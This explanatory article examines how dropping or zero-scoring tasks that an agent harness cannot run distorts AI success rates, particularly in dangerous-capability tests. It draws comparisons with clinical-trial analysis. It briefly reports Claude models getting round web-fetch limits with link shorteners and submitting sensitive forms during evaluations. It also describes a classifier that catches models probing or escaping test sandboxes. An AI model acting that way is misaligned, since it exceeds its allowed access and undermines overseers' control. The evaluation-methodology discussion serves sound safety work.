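# How excluding tasks an agent harness cannot run distorts dangerous capability estimates

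## How an agent evaluation turns tasks into a success rate

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read files, query a server and try again after an error. Companies, governments and academic groups test agents on sets of tasks and usually report one figure, the percentage of tasks the agent solved. Many of these tests measure ordinary usefulness, such as whether an agent can fix a bug in a program. A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether the agent could do serious harm, for instance by breaking into a computer network. In any of these tests, the software sometimes cannot start a task or crashes before it records a result, and the evaluator has to decide whether to include that task in the total when calculating the percentage.

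### One task, from description to score

Capture-the-flag exercises are security puzzles in which the player exploits a weakness in a system to find a hidden string, the flag. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built a test for AI agents from 40 of these exercises, taken from four professional competitions. One task, MOTP (short for "multiple one-time password"), illustrates how a puzzle is turned into a score.

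The agent's task is to capture the flag on a web server, and the task description lists the files of a small website. The site has two flaws. One file leaks the username and password, which are both "admin". Another file checks the one-time code with a loose comparison, so a visitor can pass the check by sending a true/false value instead of the code. A player who spots both flaws can log in and read the flag.

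The agent works inside a container, an isolated bundle of operating system and files that behaves like a separate machine. The container runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security work, and holds a copy of the website's files. A second container runs the live website. The agent's copy contains a dummy flag, and the real one is only on the live server, so the agent has to carry out the attack to get it.

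The agent runs in a loop. The model receives the description and writes a response with some reflection, a plan and a single command. Software executes the command in the container and returns the output to the model, which then writes its next response. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 rounds, and the model could see only the original prompt and the last three exchanges. When the agent submits an answer, a program called a verifier (other evaluators call it a grader or scorer) compares it with the stored flag. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. An attempt is one complete run, from description to score.

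The harness, also called a scaffold, is everything in this account that surrounds the model, including the containers, the loop and the verifier. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides it into an agent harness, which turns a model into an agent, and an evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades the results. A fault in either part can leave a task without a score, so for counting tasks the two are treated here as one harness. Putting the parts together takes little code. In the guide to Inspect, the evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a short script names a file of challenges, an agent with a command-line tool, a limit of three attempts, a scorer that looks for the right string and a Docker container to run it all in.

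The harness also affects how well a model does on the tasks that run. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o three attempts at each task and kept the best. It solved seven of 40 tasks (17.5%) with the standard command-line harness and four with a fuller simulated terminal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from seven to eight with the same change. Memory and processor limits matter too. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between its set-ups with the most and least resources. A success rate therefore describes a model and a harness together.

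### One attempt or several

Language models vary from run to run, and an agent that finds the flag on Monday may miss it on Tuesday. Evaluators call the chance that one attempt succeeds pass@1, and the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds pass@*k*. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.2 and three attempts, this comes to about 49%.

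In practice nobody knows *p*. The obvious shortcut is to put the observed share of successes into the formula, but Chen and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that this gives too low an answer on average. Their alternative is to make *n* attempts, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the *c* successes, and ask how often a random choice of *k* attempts out of the *n* would contain no success at all:

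estimated pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose an agent succeeds twice in ten attempts. There are 120 ways to pick three attempts, 56 of which contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The shortcut would have given 49%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the estimate depends on each attempt being an independent sample from the model. A second attempt that starts from the transcript of a failed first attempt is not independent.

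Evaluators score a whole task set by averaging over the tasks, which hides how successes are spread across them. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half has a pass@1 and a pass@3 of 50%. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@3 is 87.5%. The two are about equally good for a customer who needs the right result the first time, but an attacker who can easily retry would much prefer the second. This is a reason to look at pass@*k* when assessing dangerous capabilities.

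A task that never ran has *n* = 0, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The task is therefore left out of the average unless the evaluator assigns it a score.

### What the danger tests are for

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argues for testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. It distinguishes what a model can do, which dangerous capability evaluations test, from what it is inclined to do. The capabilities it lists include cyber-offence, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and "self-proliferation", in which a model breaks out of its environment and keeps itself running elsewhere. The paper recommends that sufficiently worrying results lead to a delayed or paused training run, a restricted release or tighter security around the model.

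Success rates already serve as public evidence of danger. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI pointed to a rise from 27% to 76% on capture-the-flag exercises between two models released a few months apart. The company said it was planning as though each new model could reach its "high" level of cyber capability.

The reverse inference, from a low score to safety, needs a rule-out threshold: a score below which the developer concludes that the model lacks the capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a version of it. For its automated tests OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, levels of performance that suggest a model may have become dangerous. If the scores stay below them, an internal group of company leaders is free to decide that the model falls short of the "High" and "Critical" danger levels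 and that nothing more needs to be done. The rule is permissive rather than automatic, since the group can also order more research and is meant to weigh how robust the tests were. (These are the terms of version 2; Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way.)

This reasoning is called an "inability argument" in the literature on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an argument of this kind, in which the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The argument lists capability red lines and gives evidence that the system has not crossed each one. A low success rate is natural evidence to offer, but its value depends partly on whether the red line is in the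 right place. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says a threshold should correspond closely to a threat model, which is a detailed account of how the harm would come about.

Developers have found it harder to rule out dangerous capabilities as models have improved. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Ho and Berg, quotes Anthropic's statement that "clearly ruling out" the relevant weapons risk was not possible for Claude Opus 4. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. *Path to Astra* reports that by September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview,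 Anthropic wrote that it would put less emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out", and that the model had saturated many of Anthropic's most objective tests. Rule-out reasoning is probably strongest now for weaker models, and for capabilities on which the strongest models still score low. In those cases, a few missing tasks can determine whether a model falls above or below the threshold.

### The arithmetic of missing tasks

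The planned task set is the *N* tasks that an evaluation set out to run, fixed before anyone sees a result. Coverage is the share of those tasks that the harness ran and scored. An evaluation can report two success rates. The runnable-task rate is the number of tasks solved divided by the number run and scored. The full-set rate is the number of tasks solved divided by *N*, so it counts every unrun task as a failure.

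Neither is quite what a reader wants to know, which is how the model would have done on all *N* tasks with a harness that could run every one of them. Call this the true rate. It is true only of this planned set, and whether the set represents hacking in general is a separate matter. The true rate is a weighted average of two parts:

true rate = coverage × rate on run tasks + (1 − coverage) × rate on excluded tasks.

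Subtracting the true rate from the runnable-task rate gives the error that comes from leaving tasks out:

bias = (1 − coverage) × (rate on run tasks − rate on excluded tasks).

The bias in the measured success rate is the fraction of tasks excluded multiplied by the difference in success rate between included and excluded tasks. The evaluator knows this fraction exactly but has not directly observed the success rate on the excluded tasks.

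Suppose an evaluation has 50 planned tasks, of which the harness runs 40 and the agent solves 30. The runnable-task rate is 30/40, or 75%. Suppose also that the model would have solved two of the ten excluded tasks with a better harness. The true rate would then be 32/50, or 64%, so the reported rate is 11 percentage points too high. The formula gives the same result: 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.20) = 0.11. If the harness had run 98% of the tasks and the gap in success rates had been the same, the bias would have been about one point.

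Excluded tasks can also be the easier ones. A harness without a web browser might exclude simple website puzzles and keep difficult cryptography tasks. Suppose again that 40 of 50 tasks run, but the agent solves only 12 of them and could have solved eight of the ten excluded tasks. The runnable-task rate is 12/40, or 30%, and the true rate is 20/50, or 40%, so the bias is now minus 10 percentage points.

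Counting unrun tasks as failures changes the error without removing it. The resulting full-set rate is never too high, but it falls short of the true rate by (1 − coverage) × (rate on excluded tasks). In the example with hard exclusions, it is 30/50, or 60%, which is only 4 points too low and much closer than the runnable-task rate. In the example with easy exclusions, it is 12/50, or 24%, which is 16 points too low and further off than the runnable-task rate. The full-set rate is the closer of the two when the model's success rate on the excluded tasks would have been less than half its rate on the run tasks. An evaluator who has no idea why the tasks dropped out cannot tell which rate is closer, but can still calculate worst-case bounds on the true rate.

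A zero normally means that the agent tried a task and failed, so entering zeros for unrun tasks also reports unknown results as failures. The final figure then doesn't show which tasks the agent failed and which it never attempted. Anthropic's guide warns that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the usual explanation is a broken task, not an incapable agent.

### Which way the error points

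When evaluating a product, the error to worry about is an inflated score. If a company excludes the tasks its coding agent cannot run, the agent's success rate will be too high, so a customer can reasonably insist on the stricter rule of counting those tasks as failures.

In a danger test, the same strictness has the opposite effect. A low score is the reassuring result, so every unrun task counted as a failure pushes the model towards a verdict of "safe". An inflated score also does harm, such as delaying research and prompting unnecessary restrictions, but a developer can see that harm and later reverse it. A deflated score may produce no warning at all. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it discovered oversights late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound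 on capability, even when testers use the best harness available.

If the rule-out threshold in the example with easy exclusions is 35%, the model passes as safe whether the evaluator drops the ten tasks and reports 30% or counts them as failures and reports 24%. The model would have scored 40% if the evaluator had been able to run all 50 tasks.

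## Why some tasks and runs end without a score

Evaluators cannot see how a model would have done on excluded tasks, so their best evidence is often why the tasks were excluded. A licence dispute has no obvious connection with a task's difficulty, but if a run exhausts its container's memory, the model was probably attempting something demanding.

Scores can be missing for a whole task or for a single run. A harness-incompatible task is one an agent could solve in principle but a given harness cannot run or score, so no attempt at it produces a valid score. An unscored run is a single attempt that started, or should have started, but produced no valid score. Other attempts at the same task may still have valid scores.

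Evaluators can assign responsibility for a missing score by asking whether the model, the harness or the task would have to change to get a valid one.

| Cause | What usually has to change | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability, such as viewing images | Harness | Add the ability |
| Task that nobody could solve as set | Task | Repair it, or retire it for every model |
| Faulty grader | Task or harness | Fix the grader and regrade saved results |
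| Licence problem | Task | Get permission or write a replacement |
| Crash or provider outage | Harness | Run the attempt again |
| Time, memory or token limit | Harness or model | Grade what the agent left, and try a higher limit |
| Refusal | Model | Test a version that refuses less |
| Safety-classifier block | Harness | Read the transcript, or repeat the run under stronger isolation |

### Tasks the harness cannot run

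Some tasks need equipment that a harness may not have. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can repair computer infrastructure. One of its 12 tasks is to restore power to a server through its remote management controller, which a container cannot imitate. Others involve faults that appear only when several machines hold conflicting data. Four tasks run on physical machines, seven on clusters of virtual machines and only one in a container.

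An evaluator whose harness supports only single containers could therefore run just one of the 12 tasks. That task, recovering a damaged database, is among the hardest in the set. Two of the tasks that need physical machines are among the easiest, and nearly all of the 18 agents tested solved them. Excluding the other 11 tasks would probably make most of these agents look less capable than they are.

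A run can also fail because the container lacks a minor software package. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, adapted Terminal-Bench 2.0 to run under Anthropic's Claude Code harness. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agent crashed in containers without procps, a standard package of Linux utilities. Z.ai reported that installing procps, together with other fixes to the task environments, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

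Z.ai also added a note to five tasks warning the agent that it could not view images and would have to read image and PDF files some other way. These tasks are still scored, but a low score may reflect the agent's inability to view images, and readers could not tell that from the total.

Licensing concerns can also lead maintainers to remove tasks. Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests that run on UK AISI's Inspect software, includes a version of the capture-the-flag test by Zhang and colleagues. On March 4, 2026, the collection's maintainers removed MOTP, the website puzzle with the dummy flag, because of concerns about its GPL licence, which sets conditions on redistributing the code. The collection now offers 39 of the 40 tasks and reports the simple proportion solved. This exclusion is relatively harmless because leaving out one task of 40 can change a success rate by at most 2.5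 percentage points, and there is no particular reason to expect the puzzle to be unusually easy or hard.

### Defective tasks and faulty graders

A task can finish without errors and still have no correct answer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use. The agent has to report the battery percentage, but the folder where Linux lists power supplies is empty on the virtual machine. The task would be easy on a laptop, so whether the task or the harness is at fault depends on whether the virtual machine counts as part of the task.

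Dong and colleagues examined 150 runs scored as failures on five tests of computer use. Two language models judged every run from its record of reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently judged 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed. In 16 runs (10.7%) the agent had succeeded but the grader had rejected its work, and in another seven (4.7%) the task was broken. On WebArena, a test of website use, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations and was still marked as failing. On AssistantBench, which asks questions about the open web, an agent met a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots. The sample contained only recorded failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often graders pass bad work.

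Each of those 23 runs had a score of zero in the results, so it looked like an ordinary failure. An evaluator who searches only for missing scores will not find runs lost this way.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides the most detailed evidence. Its 89 tasks went through human review, checks by language models and tests for exploits before release, but Buchanan and colleagues still found defects in 28. In their audit, AI agents gathered user complaints and records of earlier runs, then proposed a diagnosis for each task. Another agent challenged the diagnosis and ran the task's reference solution to check whether it still passed. Human maintainers decided what to repair.

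In 16 tasks, the grader did not match the instructions. In 12, a software package, web page or something else outside the task had changed since the task's release. In eight, the environment was inadequate, often because the memory or time limits were too tight for a correct solution to finish reliably. Some tasks had more than one defect. Each Terminal-Bench task comes with its own grading script, so the task's author is usually best placed to fix the grader, even though it is part of the harness.

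These categories leave room for judgment. The Terminal-Bench (2026) release notes for the corrected version 2.1 count nine tasks with changed outside dependencies instead of 12. Buchanan and colleagues also found that cheaper AI auditors agreed poorly about which tasks had this problem, scoring between 0.21 and 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Running the reference solution was a more reliable check.

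When Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions, individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness gained the most. The order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions and no agent moving more than three places. That is reassuring for a customer choosing between agents, but much less so for a danger test that compares each score with a fixed rule-out threshold. Defects like these could put a model 12 points below its proper score, and comparing it with other models would not reveal the problem.

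Much of the change came from a few tasks. Five went from pass rates of 15% or less to more than 50%, mainly because their graders were repaired. The pass rate on one, polyglot-c-py, rose from 5% to 80%. Some repairs lowered scores. On overfull-hbox, a broken environment had left the grader with no correct answer to compare against, so it passed work that the repaired grader rejects. The pass rate on that task fell from 53% to 37%. Averaging the published pass rates over all 28 tasks gives about 35% before the repairs and 48% after.

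Dropping the 28 tasks would have been quicker than repairing them, but it would probably have left an easier set than the designers planned, because 19 of the 28 were hard and only two were easy.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers later removed eight tasks in version 4.0: two that the latest models always solved, two that models refused, two whose solutions had become public, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Removing a task that every model solves lowers everyone's percentage, and removing one that every model refuses raises it. To account for this, the maintainers change the first digit of the version number when evaluators must rerun their agents before comparing scores with the new version.

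### Crashes and outages

Other runs are lost for reasons that have little to do with any particular task, such as a model provider's server going down, a login failing or a container never starting. Buchanan and colleagues kept only runs that ended in a pass, a completed wrong answer or an agent timeout for their breakdown of how agents fail. They excluded all other infrastructure errors, which made up about 27% of the trials in the source data. If an evaluation lost that share of its runs, and the lost runs would have succeeded 20 percentage points less often than the rest, its reported success rate would be 5.4 points too high.

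The natural remedy for a crash is to rerun the attempt. *CheckerBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can write programs that find faults in other programs, allows at most two more attempts after an infrastructure failure. If the agent had already written its program, the evaluators reuse it and repeat only the grading. An extra attempt counts as part of the original run, so it does not add a second value to the average. If the failure persists after the retries, the evaluators record it separately and report coverage against all 300 scheduled tasks.

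Unlimited retries would also introduce bias. Some agents may crash mostly when they are already doing badly, so retries would give them extra chances on the runs they were about to fail.

In a small test, a few lost runs can noticeably change the success rate. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) compares an agent with and without an added reliability layer, using 36 Terminal-Bench runs for each version. Each version passed 17 runs, and for three runs of each, the program that reads the test results returned nothing. The two versions tie either way, with a success rate of 47.2% if the evaluator counts those three runs as failures and 51.5% if it drops them.

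The cost estimates are more fragile. One of the paper's analyses leaves out a single task with missing results, which had used 45% of the unmodified agent's input tokens. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) One case cannot establish a pattern, but long, expensive tasks are plausibly more likely to crash than short ones.

Some outages are recorded as completed runs, so they don't show up as missing results. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) compared four harnesses for small models and found that one runner had recorded eight lost connections to the model this way. The affected runs looked as if the agent had simply stopped working.

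### Time, memory and token limits

A run that hits its time limit has usually produced some work that the grader can still examine. In the data that Buchanan and colleagues analysed, 11.8% of the timed-out runs that went to a grader passed. Perhaps those agents had finished the task and were still checking their work. Automatically marking timeouts as failures would have scored these successes as zeros. Discarding timeouts would have raised the reported success rate, because it removes many more failures than successes.

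How often agents time out depends heavily on the harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, timeouts accounted for more than half of all failed runs, ranging from 18% under Google's Gemini CLI to 68% under Claude Code (though the harnesses ran different models). At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic harness. Allowing up to 32 times as long closed that gap and reduced the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. Much of the apparent difference in ability was a difference in speed, which matters less when the person using the model has plenty of time.

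Graders can also time out. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists five Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests timed out under both of the harnesses it compares, at every reasoning-effort setting. When the same tasks fail in the same way under different harnesses, the cause is probably the tasks or the machines they run on. The paper kept all five tasks in its denominators.

Memory limits give rare evidence of how lost runs would have turned out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, explains the 6-point gap between resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic had noticed that its scores differed from the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Its system killed any container that exceeded the recommended memory, even briefly, while the leaderboard's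 system allowed brief excesses.

Anthropic then ran the same model, harness and tasks at six resource levels, from a strict cap at the recommended amounts to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict cap to 0.5% with no cap. Raising the cap to three times the recommended amounts reduced errors to 2.1%, but the change in the success rate was within the range of random variation. Most of the runs that had crashed under the strict cap would have failed anyway.

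Scoring those runs as zero is nearly correct, and dropping them inflates the score. If an agent passes 60% of its surviving runs and would have failed all of the 5.8% of runs that were lost, leaving out the lost runs makes its pass rate about 3.5 points too high. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the set-ups match, so an error of this size could decide a ranking.

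Above three times the recommended resources, the pattern changed. Errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points, so the extra memory was not only preventing crashes but also letting agents use approaches that had been impossible before. On bn-fit-modify, a statistics task, some models start by installing many data-science packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

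It is hard to say whether the model or the harness is responsible for that crash. The model could have avoided it by using a leaner method, but the heavier method works on a larger computer, which an attacker could rent. A test of dangerous capabilities should therefore probably treat the harness's limit as the problem, while a test of efficient programming could reasonably blame the model.

The effect also depends on the tasks. SWE-bench, a test of software repair, needs less memory. When Anthropic raised the available memory to five times the baseline across 227 of its problems, the score rose by only 1.54 points.

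The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to reset their limits and now give every task eight hours. Frontier models rarely or never time out. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and runs that exceed the limit on output tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 had particular trouble with that limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not switched on a setting that permits longer outputs, so both the harness and Sonnet 5's long outputs contributed to these errors.

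### Refusals and classifier blocks

Refusal is the only common cause of a missing score that clearly comes from the model. *CheckerBench* counts refusals as failures, which makes sense for a test of usefulness.

In a danger test, a refusal is evidence about the model's safeguards but little evidence about its ability. A model that declines to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and anyone who gets around the refusal can use that ability. Scoring a refusal as zero therefore risks a false finding of safety. Dropping refused tasks, as the Terminal-Bench maintainers did with two, avoids the false zero. But if models mostly refuse the tasks that look most harmful, the remaining tasks may no longer cover the capability the test was meant to measure. Where the developer has a version of the model with less training to refuse, running the tasks on that version is better than scoring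 refusals as zero or dropping the tasks.

Classifiers can also end a run that the model would otherwise have continued. A safety classifier is a separate program that examines a model's activity and intervenes when it detects something prohibited. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes one that operates during testing and looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape their test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

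Here the harness stops the run, but the model's behaviour determines which runs it stops, so the lost runs are unlikely to be typical. An agent that never looks beyond the intended target will complete every run and receive a score for each, including its failures. An agent that searches widely for weaknesses will lose some runs, and in a hacking test those could include runs it would have solved. They could also be runs in which the agent was stuck and was trying anything available. Only the transcripts can show which is more common, so an evaluator who discards them loses the best evidence of whether the capability estimate is too high or too low.

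### Tasks that need the internet

Stricter containment can remove whole tasks as well as single runs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models taking unwanted actions on real websites. In some cases the model submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and in others it used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

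Whether a task can run without internet access depends on what it needs the internet for. Some tasks need it only to download things like a software package that the agent has to install. An evaluator can store the package inside the container and run the task offline. Buchanan and colleagues made similar repairs to Terminal-Bench, but they did so because tasks kept breaking when outside packages and pages changed. They removed these dependencies where possible and fixed the rest to particular versions.

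Other tasks test how well an agent can use the live web. To run an AssistantBench question offline, an evaluator would need a saved copy of every page the agent might reasonably visit. Even then, the copies would lack the dead links and CAPTCHAs that are part of using the real web.

If an evaluator disconnects the network and changes nothing else, some of the affected tasks will not start and will have no score. Others will start normally and fail every time, which is harder to notice.

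Evaluators can also restrict an agent's network access rather than allow or block all of it. The Inspect Evals version of the capture-the-flag test can run in a Docker sandbox with unrestricted network access, if the user first acknowledges the risk, or in a Kubernetes sandbox that limits which sites the agent can reach. An agent that needs to download an unusual tool might succeed in the Docker sandbox and fail in the Kubernetes one.

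Cutting off the internet would probably affect some dangerous capability tasks more than others. A self-contained cryptography puzzle works as well offline as online. A test of whether a model can rent a server and copy itself there needs a real server company or a convincing imitation, which takes work to build. Losing internet access shrinks the denominator only if the evaluator drops the affected tasks instead of rebuilding them or counting them as failures.

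### When responsibility is unclear

An agent with full control of a machine can break it, and InfraBench has an explicit rule for this. Each agent gets three attempts at every task, each in a fresh environment. If the environment fails to start, Gao and colleagues rerun the attempt without scoring it. Once the agent takes control, the attempt counts. The grader still scores attempts that time out, and an agent that cuts off a neighbouring machine loses the marks for whatever no longer works. If the damage prevents the grader from running at all, they report the attempt as "uncovered" and give it zero. Otherwise, an agent could get another attempt by breaking its environment.

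The rule suits InfraBench, since an agent that destroys the system it was supposed to repair has failed. It would suit a hacking test less well, because an agent might break into a server and then crash it before the grader could confirm the break-in. The zero would then hide a success, though the separate label would at least help a reader find the attempt. The rule also attributes faults before the handover to the harness and later ones to the agent, so a provider outage halfway through a run would apparently count against the agent.

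Token limits also make the distinction less clear. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) simulates a supply chain of four companies, each run by a language model that decides how many goods to order. The software blocks any order that breaks the rules, such as one that spends more cash than the company has, and logs it as a violation. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, as did 8 of 288 calls to GPT-6 Luna.

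Both sets of failures left a company with no valid order, but for different reasons. GPT-6 Luna had exceeded the provider's limit of 20 requests a minute, and the failures stopped once the software stayed within that limit. DeepSeek had hit a cap of 4,000 output tokens. Amar raised the cap to 12,000 for a second round, and failed calls fell to seven. In each of those, the model used all 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer.

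The higher cap helped enough that the original one appears to have been a fault in the harness. Amar thinks an even higher cap probably wouldn't fix the other seven calls, because the prompts that caused them were ordinary. If so, the model is responsible for them. This is plausible, but the experiment tried only one higher cap. An evaluator could test the explanation by raising the cap again and checking whether any answers appear.

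Amar's software originally treated every failed call as a decision to order nothing and logged it as a rule violation. In the second round, DeepSeek committed one real violation in 288 decisions, but the original method would have added the seven failed calls and counted eight. Failed calls can make a model look safer in a capability test, but here they would have made DeepSeek look more likely to break rules than it was. Amar now records failed calls and their causes separately from the models' decisions.

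## Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis in clinical trials

Clinical trials also have incomplete results. Patients stop taking their tablets, turn out not to have the disease under study, or miss the appointment where a doctor would have measured the outcome. Medical researchers have argued for decades about which of these patients to include in the analysis.

An intention-to-treat analysis counts every participant in the group to which the trial assigned them. Lewis and Machin (1993), in *Intention to treat*, give the definition that a working group of the American Statistical Association reached in 1990. It keeps patients in the analysis even if they failed the entry criteria, received a different treatment or left the trial early. A per-protocol analysis counts only participants who met the entry criteria and followed the protocol, the trial's written plan. If a patient assigned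 to surgery refuses it and takes tablets instead, an intention-to-treat analysis still counts that patient in the surgery group, but a per-protocol analysis leaves the patient out. Lewis and Machin concede that some people find it incomprehensible to count patients towards a treatment they never had.

Joseph Bell had already considered both approaches in a 1941 report on a whooping cough vaccine, which the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* (2009) quotes. Bell divided children at random into two groups and vaccinated most of one group. Families could refuse the vaccine or get another one elsewhere, so both groups included vaccinated and unvaccinated children. Bell compared the groups as he had originally formed them. He thought that comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated children directly might be useful later, if researchers had enough data to make the two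 sets comparable.

### Why assignment by chance matters

A random draw does not depend on a patient's age, habits or health. In a large trial, the two groups will therefore start out about equally healthy, even in ways nobody has measured. If many more people then die in one group, the treatment is the likely explanation.

This reasoning applies to the groups as they were formed by randomization. Excluding people before randomization does not bias the comparison, although it limits the kinds of patient to whom the result applies. Excluding people afterwards is riskier because the treatment may already have affected who stays in the trial.

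Friedman, Furberg and DeMets (2010), in *Fundamentals of Clinical Trials*, describe a trial in which excluding patients could easily have biased the results. The trial tested drugs meant to limit the damage from a heart attack, and doctors had to give them before tests could confirm the diagnosis. If a drug worked, a patient with a small heart attack might show so little damage that the later tests came back negative. The investigators kept every patient in the analysis. Excluding those with negative tests would have removed such patients from the drug groups while similar patients remained in the placebo group.

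A per-protocol analysis can be biased even when each group loses the same number of patients. Friedman and colleagues cite a trial that compared two heart drugs, propranolol and atenolol, with a placebo. About the same number of patients in each group stopped taking their tablets. On placebo, 12.5% of those who stopped died, compared with 11.2% of those who continued. On propranolol the figures were 15.9% and 3.4%, and on atenolol 17.6% and 2.6%. A per-protocol analysis would compare death rates of 3.4% and 2.6% with 11.2%, which would suggest that the drugs prevented more than two-thirds of deaths. Much of that gap probably arose because the patients who stopped the drugs were sicker than those who stopped the placebo.

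### The Coronary Drug Project

The best-known evidence about patients who don't take their pills comes from the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial that between 1966 and 1969 enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack. The trial compared a placebo with several drugs, including clofibrate, which lowers fats in the blood. Over five years, 18.2% of the men on clofibrate and 19.4% of those on placebo died, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

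About a third of the men had taken less than 80% of their pills, so their results could have hidden a real benefit of clofibrate. In 1980 the investigators published separate death rates for men who had taken at least 80% and men who had not.

| Group | Took at least 80% | Took less than 80% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 19.4% |

Men who took their pills properly died much less often than men who did not, and this gap was even larger on placebo than on clofibrate. The clofibrate row looks like strong evidence for the drug only when read alone. Comparing the men who took clofibrate properly with the whole placebo group would have suggested a benefit of 4.4 percentage points, but the benefit shrinks to 0.1 points when they are compared with the men who took the placebo properly.

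The investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, but according to the James Lind Library commentary, this made little difference to the gap in the placebo group. A later trial of aspirin after heart attacks had the same pattern. Among patients on placebo, 5.1% of those who took their pills reliably died, compared with 22.0% of those who did not.

Taking a placebo regularly is probably a sign of something else that protects people, such as a careful way of life. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* (2013) mentions a study in which people who took their placebo reliably also had fewer accidents on the road and at work. Failing health could also cause patients to stop taking their pills. Either way, a per-protocol analysis selects people who were likely to do well.

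The result can also depend on what counts as taking the pills. Friedman and colleagues describe a reanalysis of a breast cancer trial that used two definitions of adherence, meaning how closely patients keep to their treatment. The first compared the amount of medicine a patient took with a full course, and the second compared it with the amount the patient should have taken before coming off treatment. Among patients on placebo, those with the best adherence survived longest without the disease under the first definition, but those with the worst adherence did under the second. The treatment could not have caused either pattern, since these patients were all taking a placebo.

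### The Anturane Reinfarction Trial

In 1975 the drug company Ciba-Geigy began testing whether Anturane, a drug that lowers uric acid and affects blood clotting, could prevent deaths after a heart attack. The final report, published in January 1980, came close to showing that it could. That April the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve the drug for this use, and in December its reviewers Temple and Pledger published their reasons.

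Temple (2018), in *Data Quality*, gives the cardiac death counts the company presented and the counts after reviewers added back the missing deaths.

| Cardiac deaths included | Placebo | Anturane | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the company presented them | 62 | 43 | 0.058 |
| Adding patients removed as ineligible or for not taking their pills | 63 | 51 | above 0.2 |
| Adding deaths in the first seven days of treatment | 69 | 55 | 0.2 |
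| Adding deaths more than seven days after treatment stopped | 82 | 65 | 0.162 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. The company's p-value was just above 0.05. Putting back nine excluded deaths raised it much further, because eight of the nine patients had been assigned to Anturane. The apparent reduction in deaths fell from about 31% to 19%.

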